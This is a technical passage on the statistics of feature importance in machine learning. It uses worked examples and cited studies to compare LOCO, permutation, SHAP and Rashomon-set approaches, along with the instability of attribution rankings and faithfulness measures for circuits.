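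In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000-pixel images, each image is black except for one lit pixel at a random place, and the outcome Y is that pixel's brightness. A network that adds up all the pixels predicts Y perfectly. If we delete pixel 412 from every image, we can still read off the brightness in 999 images out of 1,000. In the remaining one, every visible pixel is black, so we know that pixel 412 is lit but not how bright it is. The best guess is then the average brightness, and the expected squared error is the variance of brightness. The LOCO importance of pixel 412, and of every other pixel, is therefore that variance divided by 1,000.

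Other population measures give the same result. Each pixel alone explains a thousandth of the variance, and its Shapley share is also a thousandth. By these measures no pixel matters much, yet in each image the one lit pixel completely determines the outcome. Gradient times input identifies that pixel, because it gives it a score equal to its brightness and gives every other pixel zero.

The LOCO score correctly gives how much the average error would rise if pixel 412 of the camera broke. But it describes a place on the sensor, and most people who ask about images want to know about the things in them. If the lit pixel were always in the same place, that pixel would score the full variance and the others would score zero. Aligned images, such as brain scans fitted to a common template, come closer to this case.

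In *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) contrast tables, where each column is meaningful, with raw data, where a single pixel, bit or word is not useful on its own. They point out that a model for tables is usually easier to understand if it uses few inputs, but hardly anyone would find an image classifier easier to understand because it used only a few pixels.

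Using ten blocks of 100 pixels as the variables raises each score to a tenth of the variance, which makes the scores easier to estimate. It doesn't solve the problem, though, because a block has no fixed meaning either.

We could instead describe each image by two concepts, the brightness of the lit pixel and its location. Brightness then gets the full variance and location gets zero, which matches what a person would say from looking at the images. But someone has to choose the concepts and measure them in every image. In real photographs, measuring them takes human labels or a second model, and errors in either affect the scores. If brightness were normally distributed and the labels contained as much random error as true variation, labelled brightness would get only half the variance. A list of concepts can also omit something the network uses.

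Learned features need no labels, but their scores depend on how the network is built. Our network might have one internal unit that adds up all the pixels. This unit would score the full variance, but only because it already computes the network's output. Another network could compute the same function by adding up the odd-numbered and even-numbered pixels in separate units and then combining them. Each of those units would score half the variance. Using internal features as variables therefore gives up the main advantage of population importance, which is that the score doesn't depend on which network we study.

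Learned features can also be hard to identify. Maleki, Sen and colleagues note in *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) that sparse autoencoders, which can separate the roles of a single neuron, have produced tens of millions of candidate features. Someone still has to work out what each feature means before its importance score is informative.

### Can we remove a variable and keep the inputs realistic?

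Permutation importance shuffles a variable's values, which can create cases that never occur. *Please Stop Permuting Features* (Hooker and Mentch, 2019) gives the example of a model that uses both gender and pregnancy status. After we shuffle pregnancy status, the model has to make predictions for pregnant men as often as for pregnant women. Nothing in the training data determines what it should predict for pregnant men. Similarly, when shuffling a pixel changes one of the images with one lit pixel, the result almost always has two lit pixels or none.

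Hooker and Mentch measured the effect in a simulation with ten variables, each uniform between 0 and 1. The outcome was their weighted sum plus a little noise. The first five variables had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. When the variables were independent, shuffling ranked them in the order of their weights for linear models, random forests and small neural networks. They then gave the first two variables a correlation of 0.9. Shuffling still ranked these two correctly for the linear models, but for the forests and networks it ranked them above the other three variables with a weight of 1, and often above the variable with a weight of 1.2.

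A simpler simulation shows why. The outcome depended only on x1, and x2 was irrelevant but strongly correlated with it, so the training cases lay close to a diagonal line. Shuffling x2 spread the test cases over the whole square. In the empty corners, the forests averaged outcomes from opposite ends of the diagonal, so their predictions changed with x2. Hooker and Mentch also trained 100 networks and found that predictions varied much more from network to network in the corners than near the data. In both cases, x2 looks important because shuffling it makes the models predict far from their training data.

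Correlated variables cause this error only if the model also extrapolates poorly. The two-neuron network that computes x1 − x2 avoids the error because it follows the same formula everywhere.

Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, show that a regression can be worse than a network in this respect. They predicted house values from the 13 variables in the Boston housing dataset, using a linear regression with a term for every pair of variables. The regression predicted test cases well, but shuffling a zoning variable raised its squared error by about 220, although the variance of house values was only 84.

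SHAP had the same problem. It gave the tax rate a contribution of 448 to one house's predicted value of 6, because the calculation relied on invented cases with predictions as low as −1,000. For a network with two layers of seven neurons, shuffling raised the scores of the two most important variables, but they still ranked highest. It affected a random forest even less.

#### Realistic replacements

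One remedy is conditional permutation, which keeps the new values plausible. Another is to refit the model, either without the variable or with a shuffled version of it. In the ten-variable simulation, Hooker and Mentch found that these remedies ranked the variables in the same order. The remedies also changed the order on real data. In a model of hourly bicycle rentals, temperature looked important after ordinary shuffling but quite unimportant after refitting. Every remedy requires at least one more model.

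Borgonovo and colleagues propose a fairly cheap way to draw plausible values:

1. Replace each value with the standard normal value of the same rank, so that the median becomes 0.
2. Use regression to predict the converted variable from the other converted variables.
3. Shuffle the prediction errors across cases and add them back to the predictions.
4. Convert the results back to the original scale.

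The new values never leave the observed range. If the converted variables are jointly normal, an assumption called a Gaussian copula, the new cases follow the same distribution as the real ones. In the Boston regression, the zoning variable's score fell from about 220 to 0.72. But a second method, which uses synthetic copies called knockoffs and relies on the same assumption, gave a score of 54. The paper's theory predicts that the two scores should agree, so the assumption probably fails for these data.

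Realistic replacement also changes what the score measures. In the ten-variable simulation, shuffling the first variable in the true formula gives a score of 0.167, whatever its correlation with the second. Realistic replacement gives only about 0.033 when the correlation is 0.9, because it counts only what the first variable adds to the second. Any excess over 0.167 under shuffling is therefore extrapolation error, but the drop from 0.167 to 0.033 comes from the change in what is measured, not from correcting an error. Ordinary shuffling is still the right test for a faulty data feed, which would send the network unrealistic inputs.

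Replacing pixels in a photograph with realistic values requires a model of how all the pixels vary together. Even with a perfect model, every pixel would score close to zero, because a pixel's neighbours almost determine its colour, so a realistic new value is nearly the same as the old one. A Gaussian copula can't describe even the images with one lit pixel, because it can't express the rule that exactly one pixel is lit.

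Methods that change the input only slightly, such as the gradient, mostly avoid unrealistic inputs. However, Hooker and Mentch point out that these methods can miss a large effect. If a network's output jumps when a variable crosses a threshold, but no observed case is close to that threshold, the gradient is small in every observed case even though the variable makes a big difference to the output.

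### Do the data settle the score?

Suppose a bank's table accidentally contains the same income column twice, and the outcome equals income, scaled to variance 1. A model that computes a·x1 + (1 − a)·x2 then predicts the outcome perfectly for any a. LOCO gives both columns zero importance, as it did for the identical copies earlier. The permutation importances are 2a² and 2(1 − a)², so they depend entirely on a, which the data do not determine.

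In a model with just these two weights, their random starting values determine how important each column appears. The columns are identical, so every training step changes both weights by the same amount and the difference between them stays fixed. If the weights start at 0.3 and −0.1, they end at 0.7 and 0.3, and the permutation importances are 0.98 and 0.18. If they start at −0.2 and 0.4, they end at 0.2 and 0.8, and the importances are 0.08 and 1.28. A penalty on squared weights would make the two weights equal, but that would reflect the developer's choice of penalty rather than anything learned from the data.

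Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, respond by studying all the good models at once. They call this collection a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which four witnesses describe the same event differently. It contains every model f in a chosen class F whose expected error is at most ε above that of a reference model:

R(ε) = { f in F : error(f) ≤ error(f_ref) + ε }

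They define model reliance, MR(f), as the error after shuffling a variable divided by the ordinary error, so a value of 1 means that shuffling has no effect. Model class reliance is the range of this ratio over the Rashomon set:

[ smallest MR(f), largest MR(f) ] for f in R(ε)

For example, suppose the outcome is income plus noise with a variance of 0.5, the class contains the models above with a between 0 and 1, and ε is 0. When a = 0, shuffling x1 doesn't change the error, so the ratio is 1. When a = 1, shuffling x1 raises the error from 0.5 to 2.5, so the ratio is 5. The range is therefore 1 to 5, which is wide enough that the importance of x1 depends on the model. A low maximum would mean that no good model needs the variable, and a high minimum would mean that every good model relies on it.

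Fisher and colleagues applied the idea to COMPAS, a secret commercial formula that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. They studied models that predict COMPAS scores well and concluded that race, sex and unmeasured proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion assumes that at least one good model in their class relies on those variables as much as COMPAS does. Studying a single imitation would be riskier. According to Rudin and colleagues, the news organisation ProPublica erred by assuming that race was important in COMPAS because it was important in ProPublica's own approximation.

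When Fisher and colleagues published their method, nobody knew how to calculate the range of a variable's importance across good deep networks. The calculation requires finding the good networks that rely on the variable most and least, which is at least as hard as finding the best network. Training several networks from different starting points gives part of the range, but the true range may be wider.

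#### A theorem about rankings

*The Attribution Impossibility* proves that no ranking of correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is faithful to a model if it places one feature above another whenever the model's score for it is higher. It is stable if it is the same for every model that training might produce. It is complete if it decides every pair of features, which is different from the sense of completeness in which scores add up to the output. The theorem requires only that, for two correlated features, some models score the first higher and others the second.

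The income columns illustrate the proof. A complete ranking has to put one column first, say x1. If the ranking is stable, x1 also comes first for the model with weights 0.2 and 0.8. But x2 has the higher importance score in that model, so the ranking isn't faithful to it. Putting x2 first leads to the same contradiction with the other model.

To see how often this matters, the researchers trained 20 models on each of 77 public datasets and compared the average sizes of the SHAP scores of correlated features. In 52 datasets (68%), there was at least one pair of features that more than 10% of the models ranked in the opposite order from the majority. This happened in 35% of the datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% of the others. The models were boosted decision trees, not networks.

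The paper calls 68% a conservative estimate, because 20 models can miss an unstable pair. But the figure may also be too high, because a dataset counted as unstable if any correlated pair had at least three reversals in 20 models. A pair with a true reversal rate of only 5% would meet that threshold about 8% of the time, so a dataset with many such pairs could easily qualify by chance.

The evidence on networks comes mainly from one dataset, with 30 measurements of breast tumours. Across 20 small networks, 87% of the 435 pairs of features were unstable, compared with 37% for boosted trees. Errors in estimating SHAP explain little of this, since only 11% of pairs were unstable when the estimate was repeated 20 times for a single network. But the tests also used different data for each model, which adds variation. Keeping the data fixed reduced the unstable share for the trees from 37% to 23%,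 and might reduce it for networks too.

Correlated features make a ranking unstable only if they are also similarly important. On the tumour data, two features with a correlation of 0.98 changed places in 48% of comparisons, while two others with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance did so in 2%. In real loan data from Lending Club, no correlated pair was unstable.

When this instability occurs, it can change the reasons a lender gives applicants. In a simulation with five correlated kinds of income, at least one of 25 equally valid models would have given a different main reason to 43.2% of 6,602 refused applicants. The most common swap was between salary and bonus, which may matter little to the applicant. But a lender that has to state its reasons can't defend them as the only correct ones.

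The researchers recommend averaging the scores over many models and reporting a tie when the difference is too small. For the pair with a correlation of 0.98, averages of 25 models still disagreed 30% of the time. Averages of 50 models never disagreed, but the study had only 50 models for this dataset, so each average may have used the same models.

In a preliminary test on text, an older language model was fine-tuned five times, and neighbouring tokens were ranked by how much attention they received. The rankings were unstable for about 14.5% of the pairs. The paper presents this result only as suggestive, because attention weights aren't attribution scores and the theorem's assumptions don't fully apply.

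An auditor can still measure how much the bank's own network relies on each column. The economist can give up on a complete ranking and treat the two income columns as one variable. LOCO then assigns that variable its full importance. Grouping works better for duplicated columns than it did for pixels because duplicated columns measure the same thing.

### Does an average over cases answer a question about one case?

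Suppose a network predicts a patient's response to a drug as x1 · x2. Here x1 is the dose relative to the average, with a variance of 1, and x2 is 1 for the half of patients who have a certain gene and −1 for the others. A partial dependence plot, which shows the average prediction at each dose, is a flat line at zero, as if the dose had no effect. Yet the permutation importance of the dose is 2, twice the variance of the predictions, which suggests that the dose matters a great deal. Both calculations are correct, but a doctor could not tell from either whether a higher dose would help the next patient.

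Hooker and Mentch note that a partial dependence plot is exactly the average of a set of curves, one for each case. In this example, drawing the curves separately shows that half slope upwards and half slope downwards, which the average hides.

LOCO is also an average, taken over all cases, of the variance that remains in the best prediction once we fix the other variables. Suppose a bank's best estimate rises with debt only for the 10% of applicants who have no savings. If that variance is 1 for them and 0 for everyone else, the importance of debt is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.1. This is ten times too low for the applicants without savings and too high for everyone else, for whom debt is irrelevant.

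The variance is the same for every case if the variables are independent and the best prediction is a sum of separate functions, one per variable. Even then, it doesn't show how much a variable contributed to a particular result, because that also depends on the baseline. Modeling interactions is one of the main reasons to use a deep network, so the variance will often differ between cases.

One solution is to report scores for individual cases, or averages for groups such as applicants with and without savings. This requires more data, and an analyst who doesn't know which variables interact may choose groups that hide the difference. Scores for individual cases can also mislead, since Bilodeau and colleagues proved that some popular attribution methods can fail to show even how the output responds to a small change in the input.

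Generalising from one case to all cases is equally risky. Bordt and colleagues regard counterfactual explanations, which state what would have to change to get a different decision, as one of the few methods with a clear interpretation. But they stress that each explanation applies to a single case. Advice to one refused applicant to reduce their debt by 5,000 may be useless to the next.

### Statistical tests for circuits

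Statisticians have also begun to ask how their methods could help people who study circuits. Maleki and colleagues compare the search for a circuit to variable selection, since both involve finding a few meaningful parts among a huge number of candidates. They warn that many findings are based on a small number of examples, so researchers may be choosing the cases that fit their interpretation.

One of their proposals is a measure of how much of a network's behaviour a circuit explains, similar to R² in regression. They don't give a formula, but a natural choice is

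1 − (average squared difference between circuit and network) / (variance of the network's output)

The explained share can disagree sharply with current faithfulness scores, which often compare averages. Suppose a network scores the right answer above the wrong one by 2 points on one prompt and by 6 on another, while the circuit's margins are 6 and 2. The average margins are equal, so comparing them makes the circuit look perfectly faithful. But the squared differences are both 16 and the variance of the network's margin is 4, so the explained share is 1 − 16/4 = −3. A circuit that always gave the average margin of 4 would have an explained share of 0.

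Maleki and colleagues also recommend correcting for multiple tests when researchers screen thousands of neurons. A correction would remove most chance findings, but it wouldn't show which neurons matter. Almost every neuron has some tiny effect on the output, so with enough prompts nearly all of them would pass even a strict test. Effect size is therefore more informative than the p-value. The p-value also has no clear meaning unless the prompts are a random sample from some population.

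### Tables, images, text and internal features

Text falls between tables and images. The word "refund" means much the same in most complaints, so an analyst can use its presence as a variable, but the seventh token has no consistent meaning across complaints. Removing a word can leave a realistic sentence with a different meaning, as when "not bad" becomes "bad". For internal features, replacing an activation with its value from another prompt is usually more natural than setting it to zero, but the network may never produce that value together with the other activations.

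| Variables | Same meaning in every case | Realistic removal | Data settle the score | Average describes one case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table columns | Usually | Yes, by refitting or with a good model of the other columns | For LOCO, yes, but duplicates need grouping | Only without interactions, and not for contributions |
| Pixels | Only if the images line up | Hard, and neighbouring pixels leave little to remove | For LOCO, yes, but most scores are close to zero | No |
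| Words in a text | Often for chosen words, not for positions | Sometimes, but the meaning of the rest may change | Little evidence so far | Rarely, because context matters |
| Internal features | More often than for single neurons | Partly, with activations from other prompts | No, because the features belong to one network | At best within a narrow family of prompts |
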